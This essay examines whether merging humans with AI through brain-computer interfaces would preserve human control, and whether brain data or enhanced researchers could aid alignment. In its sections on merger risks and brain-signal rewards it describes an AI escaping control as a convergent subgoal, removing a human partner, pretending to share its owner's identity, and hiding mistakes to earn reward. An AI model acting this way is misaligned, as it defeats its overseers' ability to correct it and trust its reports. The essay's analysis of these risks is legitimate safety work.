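One weakness of the comparison with the limbic system is that an unaligned AI would be a more intelligent agent pursuing different goals from its user's. People have inner conflicts, but as niplav points out, the limbic system is not such an agent in relation to the cortex. Musk's comparison also puts the AI in the place of the cortex and the human in the place of the limbic system, and the cortex sometimes overrides the limbic system's urges, as when people diet. In Urban's essay, the writer Ramez Naam imagines using a brain interface to schedule his hunger for noon and turn down his sugar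 cravings. If an AI treated its user as Naam would treat his cravings, the user would not be in control.

Neuralink's trials have not tested whether merging with AI would keep people in control of it. In *The Merge*, a 2026 cover story for LIFE magazine, Vance writes that Noland Arbaugh, the company's first patient, would have AI "fused right into his brain". The implant Arbaugh received gave him a way to move a cursor, and its decoder has no goals of its own that could conflict with his. He is a cyborg, and he told Vance that he loved the idea of becoming one, but he has not merged with an AI in Musk's sense.

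### Altman's single team

Altman, in *The Merge*, a blog post from 2017 with the same title as Vance's story, reasons from conflict and not from bandwidth. He takes it for granted that people will build superhuman AI unless they destroy themselves first. If two species both want to be dominant, he argues, they will come into conflict, because only one of them can be. Members of a single team who care about everyone else's wellbeing can avoid this. A merge is therefore "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise humans may serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the operating system.)

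In this argument, the conflict ends because the team members care about one another. Joining them together does not guarantee that, since humans belong to one species and still fight wars. Nor is it required, since a doctor can care about a patient without any connection between their brains. An AI that cared about people would be safe to live alongside even if it stayed separate. Making it care is the task of alignment, and Altman does not explain in his post how a merge would accomplish it.

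Altman's evidence that the merge has already begun also weakens his case for merging. He writes that phones tell people what to do and when, that social media feeds determine how they feel, and that search engines decide what they think. He admits that he finds it very hard to resist the algorithms. These are examples of people losing control to software. If this is an early merge, a closer one could make that loss worse.

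In a 2025 essay, Altman wrote that "the merge happens slowly," according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. A slow change leaves more time to correct mistakes, but Altman had warned in 2017 that gradual processes are hard to notice. Hyperdimensional's *I love those who do not know how to live* quotes the 2025 essay and predicts that an accelerated "fusion of man and machine" will be among the breakthroughs that help humans keep a collective grasp on the world.

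### Kurzweil's extra neurons

"It won't be us versus AI," Kurzweil says in TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, and in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* he describes AI as "evolving from within us". He argues that technology has extended human bodies and minds ever since an early ancestor picked up a stick to reach a higher branch, and that today's language models continue the series. He predicts that in the late 2030s robots the size of red blood cells will travel through the capillaries into the brain and connect its top layer wirelessly to additional digital neurons in the cloud. He expects this to have expanded human intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

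AI's origins in human culture do not guarantee that people will control it, even though language models have learned a great deal from human writing. Unlike a stick used to reach a branch, an AI agent that books a trip or writes a program makes many choices that its user never sees. Learning from human writing is also a mixed blessing, since that writing records plenty of deceit and ambition.

Kurzweil wants to add neurons in the cloud to a person's brain, whereas Musk wants to connect the person to a second mind. This difference could matter because neurons that started out blank and learned only from their owner's brain might have no goals of their own. By contrast, companies train the AI systems of 2026 on vast amounts of other people's data before anyone uses them. Kurzweil does not explain how his cloud neurons would get their abilities without also acquiring dispositions that their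 owner never chose.

### McConaghy's race

McConaghy, a former developer of AI tools for chip design, gives the most detailed version. He calls it bci/acc, for the accelerated development of brain-computer interfaces. In his slides, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he first rejects the alternatives. He argues that nobody could cage or unplug a superintelligent AI, because it would have spread itself across many computers, and humans are gullible enough to let it out of a better cage. A slowdown would fail because there are "no actual brakes". Developers who add safeguards to a finished AI would face endless jailbreaks, tricks that get a system to ignore its rules.

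McConaghy doubts that people could align something a thousand times smarter than themselves, so he would start with an AI at their own level and align it as it grows. In a 2024 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 222*), he proposes giving a person a silicon co-processor that has little computing power at first and is continuously corrected by the person's brain. He compares this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, except that a single brain would do the rating in real time. As the link became faster, the co-processor would become more powerful, until it had perhaps a thousand times the power of the brain. McConaghy hopes that it would share its owner's goals because of their long history together. When the body was about to die, the owner would discard the biological part like a fingernail and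 continue in silicon.

Starting small is a sensible precaution, because people can more easily spot and survive the mistakes of a weak system. The later steps are harder to defend, because once the co-processor is a hundred times as powerful as the brain, its owner can check only a small sample of what it does. For everything else, the owner has to trust that habits the co-processor learned earlier will carry over to untested situations. McConaghy could answer that the brain and the co-processor would check each upgrade together, so their ability to check would grow with each one. But the co-processor would then do most of the checking of its own successor, and an error it missed once would persist in every later version.

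### Is merger more than faster interaction?

All four arguments leave open what the human would do inside the merged system. niplav could not find a clear public explanation, was worried that a whole company rested on such a vision, and worked out some possible roles. The person could supply values by rating possible outcomes that the AI then tries to bring about. The person could supply thinking, for instance by making long-term plans while the AI handles the short term. Or the person could have the power to override the AI's decisions.

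Each of these gives the person a definite job that someone at a keyboard could also do. niplav concludes that most proposals for merger would only speed up the interaction between people and computers. If an implant makes people twice as good at supervising an AI, and the AI then becomes twice as capable, the advantage is gone. Faster access to an AI with the wrong goals also doesn't change those goals.

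A defender of Musk could reply that a fast enough connection differs in kind from a slow one, and the human brain offers some support. About 200 million nerve fibres connect its two halves. Surgeons have cut these fibres in some patients with severe epilepsy, and in laboratory tests the two halves can then act on different information. A few patients reported that one hand undid what the other had just done, such as buttoning a shirt. The connection evidently helps the two halves work as one agent. However, the halves of a brain grow up together, share a body, and use the same kinds of signal. A fast cable between a person and a finished AI system would provide none of these things. People born without most of the fibres connecting the two halves usually behave as one person, so speed of connection cannot be the whole explanation.

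*Research direction*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, defines merger more exactly. Its authors, who are not neuroscientists and call the idea highly speculative, suggest connecting electrodes in the brain to an artificial neural network and training the network to predict the brain's activity and write activity back. A network that had learned only to continue what its owner's neurons were doing could more plausibly be called part of the owner than a chatbot could. This answers the objection that merger is undefined, but merger of this kind is far off, because present implants record from a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons and can write back little more than crude sensations.

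### An AI that would rather work alone

If a person were joined to an unaligned AI and could change its plans, the AI would have a reason to end the arrangement, whatever its goal. An AI whose goal was to make as much money as possible would do better if its partner could not stop it from breaking the law, and one whose goal was to prove theorems would do better if nobody could assign it other work. AI researchers call escaping human control a convergent subgoal because it helps with almost any final goal. niplav argues that merger therefore keeps people safe only if the AI is already aligned or does not try to maximise anything.

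Shulman (2023), in a comment on the post *We have to Upgrade*, similarly argues that people should not let an AI they do not trust read from and write to their brains. An AI that they do trust, and that tries to help, will understand them very well through ordinary speech. On this view, people have the least need to merge with an AI when it is safe to do so.

The exception for AIs that do not maximise anything is important because it may cover the systems of 2026. These are language models with further training, and it is unclear whether any of them pursues a single goal as the argument assumes. A system with many moderate aims might tolerate a human partner, especially if its training rewarded it for doing so. The incentive to remove the person is therefore uncertain, but it is a risk worth testing for.

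McConaghy also argues that if the co-processor really is part of its owner, it makes no sense to talk of it attacking them. He concedes that it might only pretend to be part of its owner, and that the owner might believe it. His answer therefore assumes that the merger has succeeded, which is the point in dispute.

### How small can the human part become?

Merging might also leave the human part of the system insignificant. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, report AI researcher Hugo de Garis's argument that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the electronic part of a hybrid would dwarf the biological part. The hybrid would then hardly differ from a pure AI. According to the same survey, Kurzweil himself said in 2001 that connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple more decades.

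McConaghy envisages a co-processor with a thousand times the power of the brain it is attached to. The brain would then do about 0.1 percent of the computing, but the person could still have much of the control, just as a captain controls a ship while supplying almost none of the power that moves it. That depends on whether the co-processor follows the person's instructions, which again depends on alignment.

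Sotala and Yampolskiy think much depends on how the extension works. An extension that copied the brain's architecture and gradually grew into it might leave a person roughly human, with their original values. A connection to programs very unlike a brain could change how the person thinks and produce what Kevin Warwick called "cyborg values". Competition would favour whichever design performed best. The survey cites Nick Bostrom's speculation that people might hand over more and more of their skills to modules without consciousness, until nobody was left to experience anything.

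### The slow partner

McConaghy admits that a co-processor which has to stay in step with a brain might lose to AI systems without any such constraint. A rule from computer engineering shows how large the handicap could be. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, concerns tasks of which only a part can go faster. For a person and an AI who share a task, it gives:

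gain in speed = 1 / (h / s + (1 − h) / a)

Here h is the share of the original time spent on human decisions, s is how many times faster the person makes those decisions than before, and a is how many times faster the AI does the rest of the work than a person would. For example, a project might take a person 100 hours, including 10 spent on decisions, and the AI might work 100 times as fast as the person.

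| Arrangement | Hours of human decisions | Hours of AI work | Total hours | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides, AI does the rest | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 | About 9-fold |
| Person decides twice as fast | 5 | 0.9 | 5.9 | About 17-fold |
| Person makes only a tenth of the decisions | 1 | 0.99 | 1.99 | About 50-fold |
| AI makes all the decisions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100-fold |

Doubling the person's speed is a big improvement, but the pair is still almost six times slower than the AI alone. Making the AI faster would hardly help, because even with an infinitely fast AI, a pair with an unenhanced human would gain only 10-fold.

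The row in which the person makes only a tenth of the decisions matters most for control. A company could get a 50-fold gain without surgery by handing the other nine tenths to the AI. To match that with an implant, the person would have to decide about nine times as fast, which is far more than measurements of human throughput suggest is possible. Under competition, then, people are more likely to lose decisions to AI than to speed up to keep them.

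The numbers are illustrative and apply only if the person and the AI take turns. If the AI can do other work while it waits for an answer, the delay matters less, although the person still has limited time for decisions. The comparison also depends on the AI deciding as well as the person does, because finishing in one hour saves no time if the AI builds the wrong thing.

### Goals and rules

One reply is that people do not need to be fast, because their role is to set the goals. A couple who commission a house need only a few conversations with the architect, and it is still their house. If setting the goals takes 0.1 percent of a project's time and the AI does the rest 100 times as fast, the whole project goes about 91 times as fast, so human control slows it only slightly.

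This is a good reply, but it weakens the case for implants, because a person who makes a few important decisions can type them. Goals also need attention more often than the reply suggests. The couple may say they want a light, cheap and quiet house and then learn that a large window facing the road lets in noise. Somebody has to choose between light and quiet, and an architect who settles a hundred such questions alone has partly chosen the house for them. A direct link might help an AI notice when its user would care about a choice, but that is a modest aid to communication and doesn't require the two to become one agent.

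McConaghy adds that people know things about the world that AI systems miss. His early chip-design software produced circuits that looked good in simulation, but engineers rejected them because they could see the designs would not work in practice. His company kept adding constraints and eventually let the engineers guide the software. He also points out that people still control the resources, since a human enters the final password that releases $50 million to manufacture a chip. Both advantages are real but not permanent, because AI systems can learn the missing constraints and people can delegate the task of entering the password.

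Institutions could require human involvement. Regulators require pilots in airliners that can fly much of the route on autopilot. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rules like these remove the disadvantage of being slow, as long as they bind all competitors. McConaghy dismisses a general slowdown of AI, arguing that a single defector could overtake everyone else. The same reasoning applies to his own plan, because a single developer who builds an AI without a human attached could overtake all the merged pairs. If governments could prevent that, they could also require human approval of important decisions without brain implants.

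A legal requirement for human approval can still become a formality. An official who has ten seconds to approve each of an AI's decisions will approve nearly all of them. For people to keep real control, the rule would have to allow time for review and protect those who say no.

### What happens when people and AI work together?

Chess is the usual example of a successful partnership between humans and computers. Jim Rutt, McConaghy's interviewer, said, without giving a source, that for about 18 years after a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, a human with a computer could beat any computer playing alone. Humans playing with computers did win open tournaments in the 2000s, but today's chess programs are so strong that a human partner has little to add. If the example is typical, people contribute only for a while after AI overtakes them.

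Experiments in other fields are more informative. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them helped when the people were better at the task, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone. Losses appeared mainly in tasks that involved choosing between options, while results for creating content were more promising. The AI systems tested are now out of date, but the pattern weakens the case for merger because AI now outperforms people at many more tasks.

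Two later medical trials found something similar. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors difficult cases to manage. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with ordinary reference sources, but no better than GPT-4 alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked almost 1,300 people without medical training to identify what was wrong in described medical cases. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than a control group.

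The second trial showed a failure of communication. Users often left out important details because they did not know which symptoms mattered, and the models' answers did not always get through to them. Musk might take this as support, but a faster link would not have helped users identify the important symptoms, though better questions from the model might have.

People are also poor judges of how well such a partnership works. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, found in 2025 that 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools than without them, although they believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. A follow-up in February 2026 suggested that AI sped programmers up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Neither study measured how much a programmer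 adds to what AI can do alone. The programmers' mistaken impressions still matter for Musk's argument, which relies on how a union of human and AI would feel to the person.

The result that most favors human involvement comes from Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI Collectives Most Accurately Diagnose Clinical Vignettes*. They combined diagnoses that doctors and five language models had made separately for more than 2,000 cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than doctors alone or models alone because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes, and a doctor often had the right diagnosis when a model missed it.

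That benefit depends on the doctors making up their own minds. If each doctor had seen a model's answer first, many would probably have adopted it, and their errors would have become more alike. The kind of merger Musk wants would reduce their independence much further, because the AI's suggestions would feel like their own thoughts. Anyone who values people as a check on AI therefore has a reason to keep people and AI separate.

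### Would the person survive?

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider questions whether a person would survive merging with AI, which they would have to do to stay in control. Kurzweil thinks a person is essentially a pattern of information that could continue in other materials. Schneider calls this view patternism and argues that it does not support the merger he hopes for.

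An enhancement changes the pattern. People survive small changes, such as learning Spanish or forgetting a telephone number. But a millionfold expansion of intelligence would change nearly everything about how someone thinks. A patternist needs a principled way to say when the old pattern has ended and a new one has begun, and Schneider finds none. Copying causes another problem. If a computer stored the pattern of a woman's brain and two machines then ran it, each would have an equal claim to be her, but two beings cannot both be one woman. A patternist could add that a person must also follow a continuous path through space, but then nobody would survive uploading, in which a computer runs a copy of the mind and the brain is left behind.

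Schneider also thinks it is an open question whether silicon can support consciousness. If it cannot, someone who replaced their brain bit by bit might gradually stop having experiences while continuing to talk as before. McConaghy expects the co-processor to claim to be its owner whether or not this is true, so the claim would be worthless as evidence.

Some philosophers give personal identity less weight than Schneider does. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that strict identity is not what matters in survival, and that it can be enough if someone continues one's memories, character and intentions. A successor who kept the original person's values might be just as good for maintaining control, but radical enhancement could change those values. Schneider's argument also has little force against modest devices. An implant that helped someone remember names would not threaten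 their identity, though it would not let them control a superintelligence either.

### Who would get to merge?

Even a merger that worked perfectly for each user could leave most people without power. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (The Nation, July 2026), Torres asks who would own the computers that digital minds run on and who would have the chance to merge. In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not replace them. Torres contrasts this with Altman's 2017 essay and a 2016 interview in which Altman said he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud. Uploaded people would have no bodies, would not age and could share memories at will, so Torres regards them as a new species of "digital posthumans". On this view, a plan that ends in uploading replaces humanity even if it succeeds.

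Torres may be too confident that technology billionaires would keep the digital afterlife to themselves. Mobile phones began as a luxury and are now common in poor countries, because companies earn more by selling to billions of people than to a few thousand. But brain surgery is harder to make cheap than a phone. The fears about uploading also do not apply directly to an implant that leaves its user's body and brain intact.

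The question of ownership is harder to dismiss. If the third layer of someone's mind ran in a company's data centre, the company could alter it, raise its price or switch it off. When the transport agency cancelled the biohacker Meow-Meow's implanted travel card, he could still buy another ticket. Someone who did much of their thinking with a company's AI would have far more to lose by disagreeing with the company.

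Musk wants billions of people to share power over AI, so his argument depends on who could get a brain link and who would control it. He told Urban that it would be fine if everyone came from Krypton, Superman's home planet, but a serious problem if there were only one Superman and he had Hitler's personality. A link that only a few people could afford, or that a few companies controlled, would bring the world closer to the concentration of power he fears.

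## Could augmented people help make AI safe?

A brain-computer interface might help with alignment without joining anyone to an AI. Developers could use recordings of brain activity to teach AI systems more about what people think and want, or people with enhanced intelligence could do better safety research than anyone does now. Neither plan requires humans to keep pace with a superintelligence. In his comment on *We have to Upgrade*, Shulman thinks enhanced people could keep up with advanced AI for a few weeks or months at most. Enhancement would therefore have to help earlier, by improving people's decisions about the first very capable systems.

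### What could brain data add to training?

Robert Long's 2021 proposals, most of which came from conversations with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, address a shortage of data about how people think. AI systems learn about people mainly from what they write and do, and a sentence reveals little of the thinking behind it. Recording someone's brain activity as they write would give the system more to learn from. The data might also be better, because a system can produce the right sentences while relying on concepts that no human uses. Training it to match the brain activity as well as the words might make it reason more as people do.

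Long applies this to several alignment methods. In imitative amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of an AI assistant, and developers train the assistant to imitate the answer. The person then answers harder questions with the improved assistant. Long suggests that the assistant could also imitate part of the brain recording, or receive the recording as an extra input and imitate only the words. Hubinger thought the second option would be tricky to fit into the usual way of training.

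Other methods depend on human approval. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other and a person picks the winner, which gives developers only one bit of information. A brain recording might also show that the judge found the winning argument persuasive but slightly repellent, and developers could train on that difference. A reader of Long's proposals pointed out that a brain may rate something on many scales at once, such as how funny, exciting or disgusting it is, which nobody can do by introspection. But some of the brain areas involved are too deep for scalp sensors to pick up much. Researchers would also have to work out which signals correspond to which feelings.

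Long's remaining proposal is value learning, in which an AI system infers people's values from evidence about them. The same behaviour can have many explanations. Someone who skips the gym may not care about health, or may care a great deal but be tired. Brain data might rule out some explanations, even if nobody can read values directly from a brain. Long found it hard to say more without a detailed account of how the brain represents values.

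He did not know whether any of this would work better than asking people to rate answers from 1 to 10. Hubinger suggested estimating how much meaningful data a person produces in 30 minutes with a brain-computer interface, compared with 30 minutes at a keyboard. Typing at 40 words a minute yields about 7,200 bits in that time. An EEG cap with 64 electrodes, each sampled 500 times a second, yields 58 million measurements, but most of them are noise or irrelevant to the question.

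### The brain's error signal as a reward

The most advanced research uses a response that people produce involuntarily. When someone sees a machine do the wrong thing, their EEG shows a characteristic wave, called an error-related potential, within a fraction of a second. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favour the actions that earn more. A decoder that detects the error-related potential can supply this reward, so the person only has to watch.

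Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, used this method to teach a robot to obey hand gestures. The robot could move left, right or forward, but at first it could not recognise the gestures or match them to movements. Participants began by watching preprogrammed movements, 11 percent of them wrong, which provided examples for training the decoder. They then made gestures and watched how the robot responded. Its only reward was 0 if the decoder detected an error response and 1 if it did not.

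The decoder's balanced accuracy was 91 percent for seven people with a simulated robot and 90 percent for seven with a real one. This figure averages the share of errors the decoder caught and the share of correct movements it recognised, so a decoder that never reported an error would score 50 percent. The real robot learned the right movement for each gesture, although only the participant knew which was right. But it had little to learn, and the participant could have given the same feedback with a button.

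Results were weaker on a harder task in Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, where a simulated arm had to pick up a can and put it in the right place without hitting the objects around it. The decoder learned from brain recordings of 12 people who had watched a different robot, and it was 70 to 90 percent accurate for most of them. By the end of training with the brain signals, the arm succeeded in 39 percent of its attempts. It never succeeded without them when it was rewarded only for completing the task and penalised for collisions. With a detailed reward that engineers had written by hand, it succeeded in 54 percent.

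Nobody was watching the simulated arm. The software instead replayed the old recordings, presumably with an error response whenever the arm did something the researchers had defined as wrong. The experiment is therefore evidence that a robot can learn from noisy feedback, but not that the brain supplied information the engineers lacked.

Very noisy feedback can still help. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* describes simulations in which a decoder with only 60 percent accuracy made learning more efficient. When the researchers tested eight people, their decoder was about that accurate. Another review, *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, found 13 relevant studies, all done in laboratories.

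A system that needs a person in an EEG cap for every decision would be impractical, so Zhuang, Chang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the brain's response from what the person saw (*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, 2026). They recorded 32 volunteers in a driving simulator while the car in front braked at unpredictable moments, but excluded 12 because of motion sickness or lack of engagement. The network predicted from images of the road, with 82 percent accuracy, whether a scene would produce a strong response. A self-driving program in the simulator lost reward whenever it got into such a scene.

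In the braking task, the program scored 79 with the predicted brain response and 16 without it, on a scale where 100 is perfect. It scored 66 with a conventional reward based on human preferences, which took three people about ten hours of comparing 2,000 pairs of video clips. The predicted brain response improved the program's score greatly, but scores varied so much that its lead over the conventional reward could be due to chance.

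The response in this experiment was a P3, the same kind of brain signal that a P300 speller uses. It grows with surprise and effort, but it does not show how the driver thinks a car ought to behave. The network may have learned only to recognise a car braking ahead, and a programmer could have written a penalty for that without recording anyone's brain.

### From robots to chatbots

Aligning a language model would require signals of how people react to statements, which are harder to detect than reactions to a robot's movements. In *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, Gherman and Zander (2025) showed 13 students news clips about topics such as women's rights, then related statements that appeared one word at a time. The last word determined whether the student would support the statement. For example, a statement might be that Iranian women deserved more "independence", or that those who did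 not cover their heads should be "imprisoned". The researchers had used questionnaires to select students with similar views.

The decoder distinguished morally charged words from neutral ones with 78 percent accuracy, using 0.6 seconds of EEG. It could not detect whether the student agreed or disagreed, which is a serious problem for value learning because an AI system would also need to learn which side the person is on. The students had three seconds after each statement to indicate agreement or disagreement by pressing a button. In a separate test, the decoder distinguished true statements from factual errors with 66 percent accuracy.

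A later pilot study, *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026), tried to detect agreement during a spoken conversation with an AI. Two men first watched a cursor jump towards or away from a target, and a decoder distinguished welcome jumps from unwelcome ones with 67 percent accuracy for one man and 64 percent for the other. The AI then read out sentences with more or less suitable endings, such as a cook tasting salt or mould in a soup. The decoder's output rose and fell throughout the conversation but showed no clear response to the words that made the endings more or less suitable. A decoder for mental effort did better, registering increasing effort in one of two other men as a spelling game became harder.

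*Decoding user satisfaction during reading of pre-defined question–answer pairs* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that slow brain waves showed a late rise when participants were satisfied with a language model's answer, and that fast waves showed an early, brief dip when they were dissatisfied. The participants read fixed answers, so it is unclear whether the same difference would appear in a real conversation.

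These accuracies allow a rough answer to Hubinger's question. Suppose that a person approves of half of an AI's statements and that a decoder is right with probability p in either case. Each reading then provides:

information per reading = 1 + p × log2(p) + (1 − p) × log2(1 − p) bits

A brain-signal reading with 90 percent accuracy provides 0.53 bits of information, about half as much as an honest button press. At 66 percent accuracy, it provides 0.075 bits, so a researcher would need about 13 readings to learn as much as from one press. For someone whose job is to judge answers, the button is clearly better. Brain signals make more sense when people are busy with something else, such as driving, and would not stop to press a button. They could also add detail to a button press, as Long hoped, but only if decoders become able to detect more than approval.

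### Models tuned on brain recordings

Developers can also use brain data to change how a model processes language. In 2019 Dan Schwartz, Mariya Toneva and Leila Wehbe trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the brain activity of people who were reading. In 2024 Toneva, Omer Moussa and Dietrich Klakow tuned speech models on fMRI scans of people listening to stories. The tuned models relied less on the sound of words and more on their meaning, and did better on several tests of understanding. In *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?*, McCay (2026) mentions a newer method that uses EEG to change how much weight a model gives to different parts of a text.

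Results like these support Long's idea that brain data can make a model's processing somewhat more human. However, understanding a story better makes a model more capable, not more honest or more willing to accept correction.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap that Patrick Mineault and colleagues published in 2024, makes a broader case. People cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore the world without too much danger, understand what others mean, and cooperate. If these strengths come from the way brains are built and learn, AI systems that borrow from brains might share them. The roadmap's options include tuning AI on brain data, imitating the brain's architecture, and using neuroscientists' methods to find out what happens inside artificial networks. The last option seems the most likely to help, because it would be useful even if the AI had nothing in common with a brain.

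Human brains also produce lies, cruelty and ambition, so imitating one doesn't guarantee that an AI will be safe. *Workshop Presentation Group 5*, from a Foresight Institute group that met in 2023 to find cheap experiments on brain-computer interfaces and alignment, includes a proposal to force an AI's internal activity through a narrow layer that could represent only states found in human brains. That might stop the AI from thinking in ways that people cannot interpret, but it would still allow the brain states people have when they plan fraud.

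### Is a lack of data the problem?

More data and better sensors could at least partly overcome the noise in brain signals. If a decoder's mistakes are random, researchers can average them out by recording many people or the same person many times. A comment on *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* suggests that even a crude sign of fear or disgust, averaged over many people, might be more trustworthy than ratings from another AI. The sweat response that some watches measure might be enough, and this would be cheap to test.

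But averaging cannot turn a reaction into a considered value. Parents wince when a nurse vaccinates their baby, but they are still glad she did. People can also feel uneasy about a stranger's accent and be ashamed of the feeling. An AI that learned from that unease would learn something its user rejects. Researchers could usefully ask people to judge an AI's answers immediately and again a week later, after hearing the arguments on both sides. They could then check whether the first judgement and the EEG together predicted the later judgement better than the first judgement alone.

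An AI that learns from error responses also has an incentive to hide its mistakes. The brain responds only to mistakes the person notices, so hiding a mistake can earn as much reward as avoiding it. Typed ratings have the same weakness, but brain data may make it worse if the signal comes from a first impression, before the person has had time to check.

Many alignment researchers doubt that AI systems lack knowledge of human values. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want and regret, and can usually predict what most people would think of an action. The hard part is making a system act on that knowledge, even when nobody is checking and it could gain by doing otherwise. Better knowledge of people can make a badly aligned system more dangerous by helping it manipulate them. Some designs also rely on the AI being uncertain about what people want, which gives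 it a reason to accept correction. A system that could predict its user accurately might stop deferring to them.

### Smarter safety researchers

If missing data is not the obstacle, the problem may be too hard for the people working on it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which has worked on alignment since long before the present boom, have come to think so. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and they regard raising human intelligence as one of the best ways to use the extra time.

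They argue that people may have only one chance to give a superintelligence the right goals, because one with the wrong goals would not let anyone correct it. In most fields, researchers can try an idea, watch it fail and improve it, but here they would have to recognise a sound plan before testing it fully. Yudkowsky thinks that today's researchers cannot reliably do that and that hiring more people of the same ability would not help, but that much smarter people might succeed. Augmented people would also start with human feelings and attachments, which an AI would have to acquire, so making a decent person smarter seems safer than building a new kind of mind.

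The case for augmentation depends on what holds alignment research back. Some problems, such as proving a theorem, can be solved by exceptional insight, and one brilliant person may do more than a thousand competent ones. Others need experiments that greater intelligence can't speed up. Alignment probably involves both, so smarter researchers would help but would still have to wait for results. Someone far more intelligent than any living person also might not keep ordinary human values.

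AE Studio, a Los Angeles software company that also develops brain-computer interfaces, had a different reason for taking augmentation seriously. The company argued in its "neglected approaches" agenda of December 2023 that alignment researchers had explored only a small part of what might work, so it wanted to try many unlikely ideas in the hope that one would succeed. Its best-known result so far came from work on language models rather than brain implants. Borrowing an idea from research on empathy, the company trained models to represent themselves and others in similar ways, and the models deceived much less in its test scenarios.

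The January 2023 workshop reached a similar conclusion about exploring many options. Over two hours, 16 researchers and specialists sorted the possible uses of neurotechnology into six groups. These were using brain data as a reward, using it as a source of human knowledge, understanding how people form values, general human enhancement, closer cooperation with AI, and whole brain emulation, or uploading. Under enhancement, participants imagined safety researchers sharing ideas directly from brain to brain.

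Participants then ranked the groups and judged those with the greatest potential benefit to be the slowest and least feasible. This is especially discouraging because they were told to assume, when judging feasibility, that good enough hardware already existed. But the ranking only records opinions from a short meeting. Participants chose which question to work on, and since nobody chose cost, the organisers filled in those answers themselves.

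The argument for trying neglected ideas is reasonable when experiments are cheap, as many EEG studies are. It is weaker for implants that would take many years and large sums to develop, since the same money could pay for many other neglected ideas.

Genetic selection is the main alternative to implants for raising intelligence. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation can have their embryos' DNA tested and choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. In 2014 Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add about 11 IQ points if the predictions were nearly as good as they could ever be. A 2019 study estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the predictors then available. If advanced AI arrives soon, even a large gain would come too late, because the children would have to grow up first. Implants could in principle help adults who already work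 on alignment. However, Shulman points out that much of the variation in ability arises while the brain is developing, and an implant in an adult cannot change that. Implants also damage brain tissue. According to one of the workshop's organisers, a Utah array destroys about 200 neurons for every one it records. Embryo selection avoids that harm, but the future child cannot consent to the selection.

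### Would enhancement speed up AI as well?

An implant that made people better at alignment research would almost certainly make them better at building AI, so who got it would probably matter more than how well it worked. If everyone in the field became 20 percent more productive, safety researchers would get more done each year, but advanced AI would arrive sooner, and the total amount of safety research finished by then would be the same. There would also be less time for legislation and long experiments, which would not speed up. If only safety researchers became 20 percent more productive, they would finish 20 percent more research before advanced AI arrived.

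The workshop summary suggests that a technology that adds more to AI's capabilities than to alignment should perhaps not count as an approach to alignment. Developers could keep the technology confidential and offer it only to people working on safety. But the summary concedes that secrecy may be impossible if other companies are developing the same thing or if investors want access. Researchers also change jobs, and the methods they develop for safety can make AI more useful. For example, training on human ratings began as alignment research and then helped turn language models into popular products.

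Brain data could have the same effect without enhancing anyone. McCay and his colleague Michael Bain call this the "neural democratisation of AI". Better recordings would improve scientists' models of the brain, and AI developers might use those models to learn how to build systems that need less data and energy. More companies and countries could then afford to develop the most advanced AI, and governments would have more developers to regulate. McCay presents this as a hypothesis and leaves open whether the gains in safety would outweigh the risk.

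Another reply is that enhanced people might be wiser, and so more willing to slow down. *We have to Upgrade* argues that people need more wisdom as well as more intelligence, and proposes technology to heal trauma and reduce fear. Nobody has a device that makes people wiser, or an agreed way to measure whether one did. Intelligence is a poor substitute, because a cleverer person would face the same pressure as the heads of the leading AI companies. They are clever and have warned publicly about the dangers of AI, yet they continue to build it, partly because they expect their competitors to do so anyway.

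MIRI's plan deals with the objection more directly because the halt comes first. If nobody is allowed to build more powerful AI, smarter people cannot legally speed up its development, and they can use their extra ability to work on alignment. But the halt would have to last as long as the enhancement took, and some enhanced people might use their ability to evade the ban.

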